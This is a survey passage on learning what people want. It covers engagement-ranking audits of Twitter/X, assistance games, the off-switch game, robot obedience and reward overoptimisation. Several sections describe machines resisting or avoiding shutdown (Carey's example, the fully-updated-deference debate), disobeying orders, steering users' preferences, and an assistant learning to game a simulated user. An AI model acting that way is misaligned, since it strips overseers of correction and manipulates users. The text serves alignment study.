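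Mistakes of this kind are more serious when the assistant can do more. A wrong guess about the next tap wastes a moment, but a wrong guess about a purchase costs money. Coco's feedback shows only that someone accepted an offer, and people accept things they later regret.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and time spent looking. Like revealed preference in economics, this method assumes that people want what they choose. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on Twitter in February 2023.

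The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The second set served as a baseline, because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, judged the emotions in each one, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

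| | Twitter's ranking compared with the latest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| How much readers wanted tweets like these | +0.06 |
| How much readers wanted political tweets like these | −0.18 |

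Twitter's own experiments had shown that its ranking made people spend more time on the site than a chronological list did. But people said they only slightly preferred the tweets the ranking picked, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and for political tweets it suggested the opposite of their stated preference.

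The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. But the study covered one short period, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also answered questions about roughly 20 tweets in a row, which is tiring and unlike scrolling past them.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, and a language model rated how strongly posts expressed each value. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation was −0.15 for the subset of these posts that X's ranking promoted. For this subset, it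 was −0.23 among Democrats and −0.04 among Republicans, though it was slightly positive among Republicans in a repeat of the study.

Replies may explain part of this. The posts that people liked or shared fitted their values, but those they replied to hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X is known to give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Treating a reply as a stronger signal makes some sense, since writing one takes more effort. The ten-month-olds who watched a circle jump over barriers also seemed to take effort as a sign of value. But people also make an effort to argue with posts they hate, and if X then shows them more such posts, they may reply to those too.

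This explanation is plausible but unproven. The data on personal engagement cover only 961 likes, shares and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues did not test whether replying changes the ranking.

### More clicks, less satisfaction

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company's ranking can fail users even if the company cares about them more than advertising. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

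In their model, every user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each post, the impulsive side grabs another with probability p. If it doesn't, the considered side decides whether to stay. The considered side starts out interested, and after each post it stays interested with probability q. While it is interested, a post is worth v on average, and afterwards posts are worth nothing. The time spent on one post would be worth W elsewhere. If we count each post as a click, a visit has on average:

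clicks = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts the person wanted to see, and the second covers those they saw because they couldn't stop. The considered side knows roughly what a visit will be like, and doesn't open the app if it expects the satisfaction to be negative.

The figures below follow from the formulas if v is 3 and W is 1, which means each wanted post brings a net gain of 2 and each unwanted one a loss of 1.

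| Feed | p | q | Clicks per visit | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
| Slightly more tempting | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 9 |
| Much more tempting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Too tempting | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| More interesting, but not tempting | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 18 |

Making the feed much more tempting and making it more interesting both raise clicks from 5 to 9, but satisfaction falls from 10 to 6 in the first case and rises to 18 in the second. A company that sees only the clicks cannot tell which change it has made, just as the observer in the corridor could not tell a love of gardens from a fear of dogs.

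If the company keeps making the feed more tempting, clicks keep rising until they reach 15 per visit, when p is about 0.91. By then satisfaction has fallen to zero, and if the feed becomes slightly more tempting, the person deletes the app. The company would struggle to understand why, because its figures had been improving all along.

Temptation can accompany higher satisfaction if more tempting posts are also better. When v is 3 + p, satisfaction rises from 10 to about 11.5 at a p of 0.55, then falls. Clicks can also be a poor guide to satisfaction even when nobody acts on impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may have to watch six short videos when one good one would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, whenever the feed with the most clicks is not the most satisfying one, it must either be more tempting than the most satisfying feed or last longer but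 offer less value per post.

The model contains no data about real users, and real people don't divide neatly into two sides. It also assumes that the considered side's wishes are the ones that count. Most people would agree about the crisps, but this is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that assumptions of this kind can't be derived from any record of behaviour.

### Asking people what they want

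Surveys can distinguish cases that look the same in click data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay. Users of the much more tempting feed would report that they wanted 5 posts and saw 9. The difference of 4 equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8. Users of the more interesting feed would report no difference. Companies collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, but a few answers may be enough to show whether clicks are a good guide for a particular kind of content. The company can then rely on clicks for the kinds of content where they are a good guide.

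Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated and picked the ten that the person said they most wanted to see. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this selection was happier, less angry and less partisan. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

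Whether this is an error depends on what the ranking is for. The answers may well have been sincere, and people are entitled to avoid their opponents. But a ranking based on those answers might leave people with an even more one-sided view than ranking by engagement does. The simulation used a small set of tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, and there may have been few polite ones from the other side. It therefore cannot show what would happen if people could choose from all tweets.

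Other errors are simpler. People may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. They get tired, and their answers may not predict what they do. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than words for these reasons. Someone who says they want documentaries but watches comedies every night might be weak-willed, or might just be describing the person they would like to be.

Stated and revealed preferences go wrong in different ways, which is a reason to use both. An inference is fairly safe when they agree, and any disagreement shows where the behavioural model needs work or where it would be worth asking people again. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop with experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many companies already use survey answers in their rankings and that this can bring users back more often. Platforms still rely mainly on engagement, partly because they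 have much more data on it and partly because advertisers pay for attention.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think better measurement would not solve the problem. In their view, people construct preferences when they need to choose, out of reasons and values such as health, beauty or loyalty. Preferences are therefore not basic facts about a person that a machine could uncover with enough data. A record of choices leaves out those reasons, so it gives little guidance about a new kind of choice.

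They also doubt that people always have a ranking to infer. In one example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may have no preference between the two without considering them equally good. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would be enough to make moving the better option, and for many people it wouldn't be. A reward function has to give each option a number, so it always implies either a ranking or a tie. Ordinary reward functions also have trouble representing wishes that depend on past events. Keeping a promise is good only because the promise was made, and a reward that depends on the present situation misses this unless the description of the situation includes the promise.

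Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by several separate standards, weighs the standards against each other as far as possible, and then acts. A machine with such a model could recognise when the person's values don't settle a choice, and leave that choice to the person. Choices alone may reveal too little about the standards. Language models could supply part of the missing information, because they have learned from text much of what people mean by words such as "helpful" or "honest".

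Their larger proposal is that AI systems should aim to meet the standards that fit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people they affect should negotiate these standards. Learning a reward function from behaviour would then suit only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. Route planning is such a task, since drivers trade minutes against tolls every day and rarely agonise over it. The method would not suit a news feed, because a feed affects what people believe and how they feel about their neighbours.

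Milli and colleagues tested something like a role-based standard on a small scale. A variant of their simulation ranked tweets by users' ratings and broke ties in favour of the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. The rule against hostility came from the researchers, not from the users' ratings. This illustrates the main difficulty with the proposal, which is that somebody has to choose the standards, and people disagree about them at least as much as they disagree about tweets.

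The objection is stronger against letting inferred preferences settle what a machine should do than against inferring them at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves point out that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. Even an assistant that follows the best standards has to find out whether someone wants coffee or tea.

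## Assistants that learn what a person wants while acting

An assistant that doesn't know whether someone wants coffee or tea can ask, wait for a hint, or bring one and watch the reaction. The person can also deliberately teach it. None of this is possible for a learner that only studies records of behaviour. But an assistant that acts can also overrule the person or change what the person wants.

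### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a game between a person and a machine, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Formally, it is a Markov decision process in which both players act, with the reward:

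R(state, person's action, machine's action; θ)

The parameter θ stands for what the person wants. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it sees what the person does. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always the person's reward, and it uses what it learns only to work out how to increase that reward. For example, if it infers from watching someone's mornings that they want coffee, it would try to help them get coffee rather than want coffee for itself.

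The game also gives the person a reason to teach. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. For example, a person who makes coffee as if alone would not show the robot where the spare coffee is.

In an example from the paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. Two staples are then worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if the robot sees two staples and assumes the person was just doing the task well, it will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

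Solving such games is slow because each player's best policy depends on the other's. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduce the computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using the fact that the person already knows the reward. Their method also works for people who are not perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

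In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which the person sees something about the world that the assistant can infer only from the person's actions. They give the first efficient algorithms for this problem, which in the long run achieve at least about 63% of the value that the best pair of policies would. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

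### When a machine has reason to leave its off switch alone

Suppose a machine is considering an action worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to press the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), analyses this choice for a machine that aims only to maximise the person's reward.

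Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, they allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If they err 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4. In general, if p is the probability that the action is good and e is the person's error rate:

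value of acting = 10 × (2p − 1)

value of deferring = 10 × (p − e)

Deferring beats acting when e is smaller than 1 − p, which means that the person would be wrong less often than the machine.

| Probability that the action is good | Person's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | **6** |
| 0.6 | 20% | 2 | 0 | **4** |
| 0.6 | 45% | **2** | 0 | 1.5 |
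| 0.95 | 20% | **9** | 0 | 7.5 |

If the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes of the action. Deferring helps because the person's decision gives the machine information it lacks. A switch that went off at random half the time would give it no information, and deferring would be worth only 1.

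Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a machine whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve:

advantage of deferring = variance × responsiveness − |average| × probability that the person overrules the machine

The average and variance describe the machine's belief. Responsiveness measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action when its value rises by one unit. The machine therefore has most reason to defer when it is unsure and the person's decisions track what is good for them. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool has little reason to defer, because it is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to know when to switch it off.

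If the machine is certain, even a tiny error rate makes deferring worse than acting on its own judgement. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the same point in a model where the person first communicates a preference. If the person is imperfectly rational, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of human error. The pattern can matter as much as the rate. In the example above, deferring is worth 4.2 if the person never stops a good action but lets 45% of bad ones through, and 1.5 if the person also stops 45% of good ones.

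The result assumes that the machine's probabilities are right, that asking the person carries no penalty, that the game ends after one decision, and that the person is the machine's only source of information about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the machine has another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide. Designers also cannot simply make the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to tell which actions are worth proposing.

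### Obedience and wrong models

A machine that infers what people want will sometimes disobey them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The paper proves that if the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model does better by inferring the person's preferences than by always obeying. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

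This is an improvement only if the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose someone tells a robot to take the long way to the kitchen because a baby is asleep by the short one. If the robot's model doesn't include noise, the order will look like a mistake. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the one that always obeyed, so including too many features is safer than including too few.

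The researchers also found a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it estimates the preferences that best explain that order alone, then checks whether those preferences would have led it to take the ordered action. They nearly always would if the robot's model is good, so if they often don't, the model is probably missing a feature and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the performance of robots with missing features without making the others do worse. But the method relies on one particular way of estimating preferences, and the simulated people made only Boltzmann-style errors.

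*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a programming error that the machine doesn't account for. In the simplest example, a machine chooses between a safe course worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows the risky course's value and can give orders. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the machine calculate +54 instead of −50. A faulty machine then takes the risky course whatever the person says, because it calculates that both possible values are higher than 1. In 5% of all cases this loses 50, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in the remaining cases.

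Telling the faulty machine to shut down doesn't help, since it calculates that shutting down is worth 0 and carrying on is worth at least 2. Carey goes through several safeguards:

| Safeguard | Best average result the person can achieve |
|---|---|
| The machine decides whether to follow a shutdown order | Below 0 |
| The machine has to follow shutdown orders | 0.9 |
| It has to follow them, but can avoid situations where the person can give one | Below 0 |
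| It also gets a large reward for shutting down | 0, because it always shuts down |
| It gets compensation for shutting down, and avoiding the switch costs it a little | Above 0 |
| It gets the same compensation, and avoiding the switch gains it a little | Below 0 |

The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the machine has the right beliefs about the person's reward. Carey chose the 10% figure for illustration, so the example doesn't show how common such errors are. But it shows that uncertainty about the reward can't replace a working off switch, which people need most when the designers have made a mistake.

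### Whether deference lasts

Another difficulty, shown in the last row of the off-switch table, is that a machine that has become 95% sure no longer defers to someone who errs 20% of the time. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a machine uncertain about its objective has a better option than accepting shutdown, which is to learn what it needs by observing people and then act without them.

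Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, debated this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Yudkowsky argues that the machine will stop learning once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain what the person wants. Because it can foresee this, it has reason to resist shutdown long before then.

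Russell replies that the machine would start with a broad prior and act cautiously or ask permission while it had more to learn. It could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. If observing people is harmless, he sees no problem with the machine continuing to do it, and if it might cause harm, the machine has a reason to ask first. He adds that a machine whose reward function was off by 0.1% would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

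As the table shows, whether fading deference harms the person depends on whether the machine's confidence is justified. If the machine is right to be 95% sure, the person gets 9 when it acts and 7.5 when it defers. If the true probability is still 0.6, the person gets 2 when it acts and 4 when it defers. Yudkowsky expects the confidence to be unjustified, because he thinks nobody knows how to write a learning rule that ends up close to what people value.

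The earlier results on wrong behavioural models give this worry some support. Even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can leave the inferred reward function off by far more than Russell's 0.1%, however long the machine observes. But those results are worst cases, and a machine that also learns from answers and corrections has more evidence than one that only watches.

### Building houses in Minecraft

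For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint, and the assistant sees only what the person does, not the blueprint. The assistant can move around, place blocks and break them. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block placed or broken and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

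Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best of many variants built only 7% of the house. They suspected that PPO struggled because it had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from the same noisy score.

Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each point of the finished house and what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to simulate many sequences of moves and estimate how much each would help. After each round of training games, in which the true blueprint is known, the researchers update the predictions and train the network to choose the moves the search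 favoured. With the same simulated person as before, this assistant built 27% of the house.

Training takes far more games than people could play, so the assistant needs a simulated partner, and the choice of behavioural model for that partner mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people. People finished about 25% of a house in three minutes. A simulated builder close to Boltzmann rationality finished 79%, and one that only imitated the recordings finished 9%. A model that combined imitation and planning finished 26% and predicted people's actions well, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

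They compared this assistant with two others. One, similar to code-completion software, predicted what the person would do next and did it when confident. The other had also learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
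| Imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house once for practice and four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra layer.

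This study is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully on uncertain inferences about real people, at least in a game. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat the usual ways of training assistants, because the imitator had only about nine sessions of expert help to learn from and the study included no comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The assistant also had no off switch to disable, so the study does not test whether it would defer to someone trying to stop it.

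### Deciding when to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same approach to language models by treating each message as an action. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method, REVOIR, for deciding whether to ask a question or get on with the task.

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that someone wants coffee and a 40% chance that they want tea. The right drink is worth 10 points to the person, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question takes away 1. Fetching coffee at once is worth 6 on average and asking first is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. If it is 95% sure that the person wants coffee, fetching coffee at once is worth 9.5, so it should not ask. It also should not ask if the person can swap the wrong drink for the right one, losing only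 2 points, because fetching coffee at once is then worth 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 9.2 even when the assistant is only 60% sure.

REVOIR makes this comparison for requests in ordinary language. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could do the task after hearing them. On a test of planning household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned, whether or not a question would have helped.

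Waiting can be as useful as asking. *MindZero* (2026) describes a helper that watches someone assemble coloured blocks and has to guess which two blocks the person wants. A helper that waits too long has little left to help with, while one that commits too early may choose the wrong pair and get in the way.

### Simulated users and real ones

REVOIR's tests used language models to simulate users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the test harder by giving the assistant a model of the user that differed from the one producing the answers. But simulations like this leave out people who don't know what they want, don't answer every question or get annoyed.

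An assistant can learn to exploit a patient simulated user. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user revealed another part of its request whenever the assistant asked if there was anything else, so the assistant soon learned to repeat that vague question. Training with a stricter simulated user fixed this. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that training in long conversations did not reliably beat training on single replies unless the simulated user was human-like enough.

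Tests with people avoid some of these problems. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), participants could stop the assistant's questions whenever they liked. But in both this study and the Minecraft one, the researchers supplied the goal as a target image or a blueprint. Neither study shows how an assistant copes with someone who has only a vague idea of what they want, or who changes their mind halfway through. Small studies also cannot measure rare, serious failures. If none of 16 participants has a bad experience, the true rate of bad experiences could still be more than one in ten.

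Most of this research also assumes a single person. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that when a machine serves several people, each may have a reason to mislead it. A flatmate who slightly prefers a warm room might act as if they were freezing. Fickinger and colleagues examine how far people are discouraged from pretending when they also suffer the results, as a flatmate does who turns the heating up too high and has to sit in the heat.

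### Assistants that change what people want

In a standard assistance game, the person's preferences, θ, never change, but real preferences can change and an assistant can influence how. (A person who is still finding out what they like is a different case, because their underlying preferences stay the same.) *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces the single reward function of a Markov decision process with a family of them, one for each set of preferences the person might have. These functions can give the same event different values, and the machine's actions can affect which one the person has at any moment.

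Suppose someone values an evening with a documentary at 6 and an evening with a thriller at 4. An assistant chooses what they watch for ten evenings. If it shows only thrillers, their taste changes after two evenings, so that they value thrillers at 9 and documentaries at 1.

| Preferences used to judge the ten evenings | Documentaries only | Thrillers only |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person had at the start | 60 | 40 |
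| Those the person has on each evening | 60 | 80 |
| Those the person has after the change | 10 | 90 |

An assistant that maximises the person's satisfaction each evening will change their taste, although the person would have objected at the start. It can do this without false information, and all its inferences about the person may be correct. The 2024 paper shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward such questionable influence. The person's satisfaction afterwards does not prove that the influence was acceptable, because the influence produced that satisfaction.

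One possible reply is to judge everything by the preferences the person had at the start. This removes the reason to manipulate the person, but it would make the assistant resist changes the person might welcome, such as coming to enjoy exercise. Another is to allow only the changes that would have happened without the assistant, but these are difficult to estimate when people use the assistant every day. Forbidding all influence is not an option, since even an honest recommendation can change someone's taste.

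A third possibility is to ask people in advance which changes to their preferences they would accept. Someone might agree to let an assistant help them enjoy running but not let it make them want more time on their phone. This respects the person's own view of who they want to become, although the assistant's wording of the question can influence the answer. It also requires a separate record of what the person agreed to, because someone who chose to acquire a taste for thrillers and someone the assistant steered into it may watch the same films.

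## Tests with a known answer at rising capability

An assistant can ask someone whether they liked a result, but nobody can compare the reward function it inferred with the person's actual one. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation, as Shah and colleagues did when they tested their learned behavioural models. Repeating such a test with stronger systems can show whether inference errors become more or less harmful.

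### Setting up the test

The experimenter writes down the true reward function. A simulated person acts on it, or uses it to choose between pairs of outcomes. The learner sees only the actions or choices and infers a reward function from them. An optimiser then searches for the policy that scores best on the inferred reward, and the experimenter calculates that policy's score on the true reward.

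Capability can rise at several points in this process. A more capable learner may infer the reward more accurately, while a stronger optimiser may find more of the errors in the inferred reward. A more capable machine is also more likely to act in situations where nobody has observed the person, such as the corridor after the dog has moved. When a company releases a new model, all three tend to change at once, so nobody can tell which caused a better or worse result. In a simulation, the experimenter can vary the learner, the optimiser or the situation while keeping the other two fixed.

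### Why prediction accuracy is a poor score

The easiest way to score an inferred reward function is to count how many of a person's choices it predicts. Suppose someone values coffee at 10, tea at 5 and water at 0. The table compares this accuracy with regret, the value lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one.

| Inferred ranking | Pairs ranked correctly | Regret with all drinks available | Regret when the coffee runs out |
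|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, water | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee, water, tea | 2 of 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Tea, coffee, water | 2 of 3 | 5 | 0 |

The last two rankings are equally accurate, but they do harm in different situations.

Optimisation makes accuracy even less informative, because an optimiser selects answers with unusually high scores, and some of those scores are mistakes. Suppose a reward model judges 99% of ordinary programs correctly but gives top marks to the other 1%, which look clean but contain a hidden bug. If a machine writes 16 programs and submits the one with the highest score, there is a 15% chance that at least one of the 16 has a hidden bug and gets top marks. With 100 programs the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%.

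Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret. But no fixed level of error is low enough for every set of test data, mainly because optimisation leads the policy into situations that were rare in the data.

Regret measures the harm directly, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that measuring it requires training a policy, which is slow, and that a bad result may come from the training rather than the inferred reward. A good result may also hold only in the environment tested. For example, the error in the table's second ranking, which is based on an example in their paper, shows only when the coffee runs out.

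### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the inferred and true reward functions directly, using a distance called EPIC. It first removes potential shaping, which doesn't affect the best policy. To do this, it replaces each reward with:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. A potential that lowers the reward for leaving a state lowers every reward for leaving it by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of steps:

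EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret of the best policy, even in a new environment, provided the chosen steps cover what the policies do there.

The researchers tested this in a simulated maze where the true reward was known. They trained new policies on several reward functions, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns under the true reward are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

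| Source of the reward function | EPIC distance from the truth | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, reward for states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, reward for states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
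| "Mirage", designed to fool the test | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned reward functions, a small distance predicted a good return in both mazes. Mirage is correct everywhere except at one distant spot, to which it gives a higher reward than the real goal. The distances in the table come from random steps, which rarely reached that spot, and a distance can't reflect an error in a place the test never visits. When Gleave and colleagues added an expert's steps, which helped the test data get around the wall, the distance for Mirage rose to 0.40.

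The two reward functions from inverse reinforcement learning also gave bad results when the finished functions were used to train new policies. The policies that learned alongside them had earned −5.4 and −5.1, nearly as much as with the true reward, so testing only those policies would have missed the problem. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found similar failures when they reused learned rewards to train new policies. A known-answer test should therefore include training a policy from scratch.

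EPIC also has a technical weakness. It averages over random combinations of states and actions, so it evaluates a learned reward function on steps unlike any in its training data, including some that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that the function's values may be inaccurate on such steps.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of reward distances that account for where actions lead. One of these is the measure that Skalse and Abate used to study wrong behavioural models. None of them is affected by potential shaping, S′-redistribution or changes of scale. They give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so if the distance is small, no switch to a policy that the inferred reward rates at least as highly can lose much true value, and if it is large, some such switch loses a lot.

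In a test with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.78, and that of a comparable version of STARC was 0.86. Estimates are less reliable in continuous environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, STARC put four reward functions in the right order, but gave a distance of about 0.9 for one equivalent to the true reward function, when the distance should have been 0.

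A learner can also do well on regret and badly on distance. For example, it might learn a film viewer's favourite genre but not how much the viewer values the others. Distance is therefore more informative if the available options may change.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the founding experiment on the effect of optimiser strength. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons.

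In one version of the experiment, the language model wrote n answers to each prompt and the small reward model picked its favourite. This is called best-of-n. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and the researchers measured how far it moved the system from its original behaviour:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With d as its square root, the gold model's average score followed a simple curve:

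R = d(α − βd)

Here α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors overtake it. This β is not the rationality parameter. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True reward (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
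| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 180,000 | 11.10 | 3.33 | 0.00 |

True reward peaks near n = 43 and falls back to its starting level near n = 180,000. The small reward model's score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d, so anyone watching only that score would miss this overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted afterwards.

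Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to errors that appear outside the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in every training example, for instance, the model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random noise alone would not explain the fall. If the model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, with both following bell curves of equal width, true reward would keep rising by half a point, on average, for each extra point of score.

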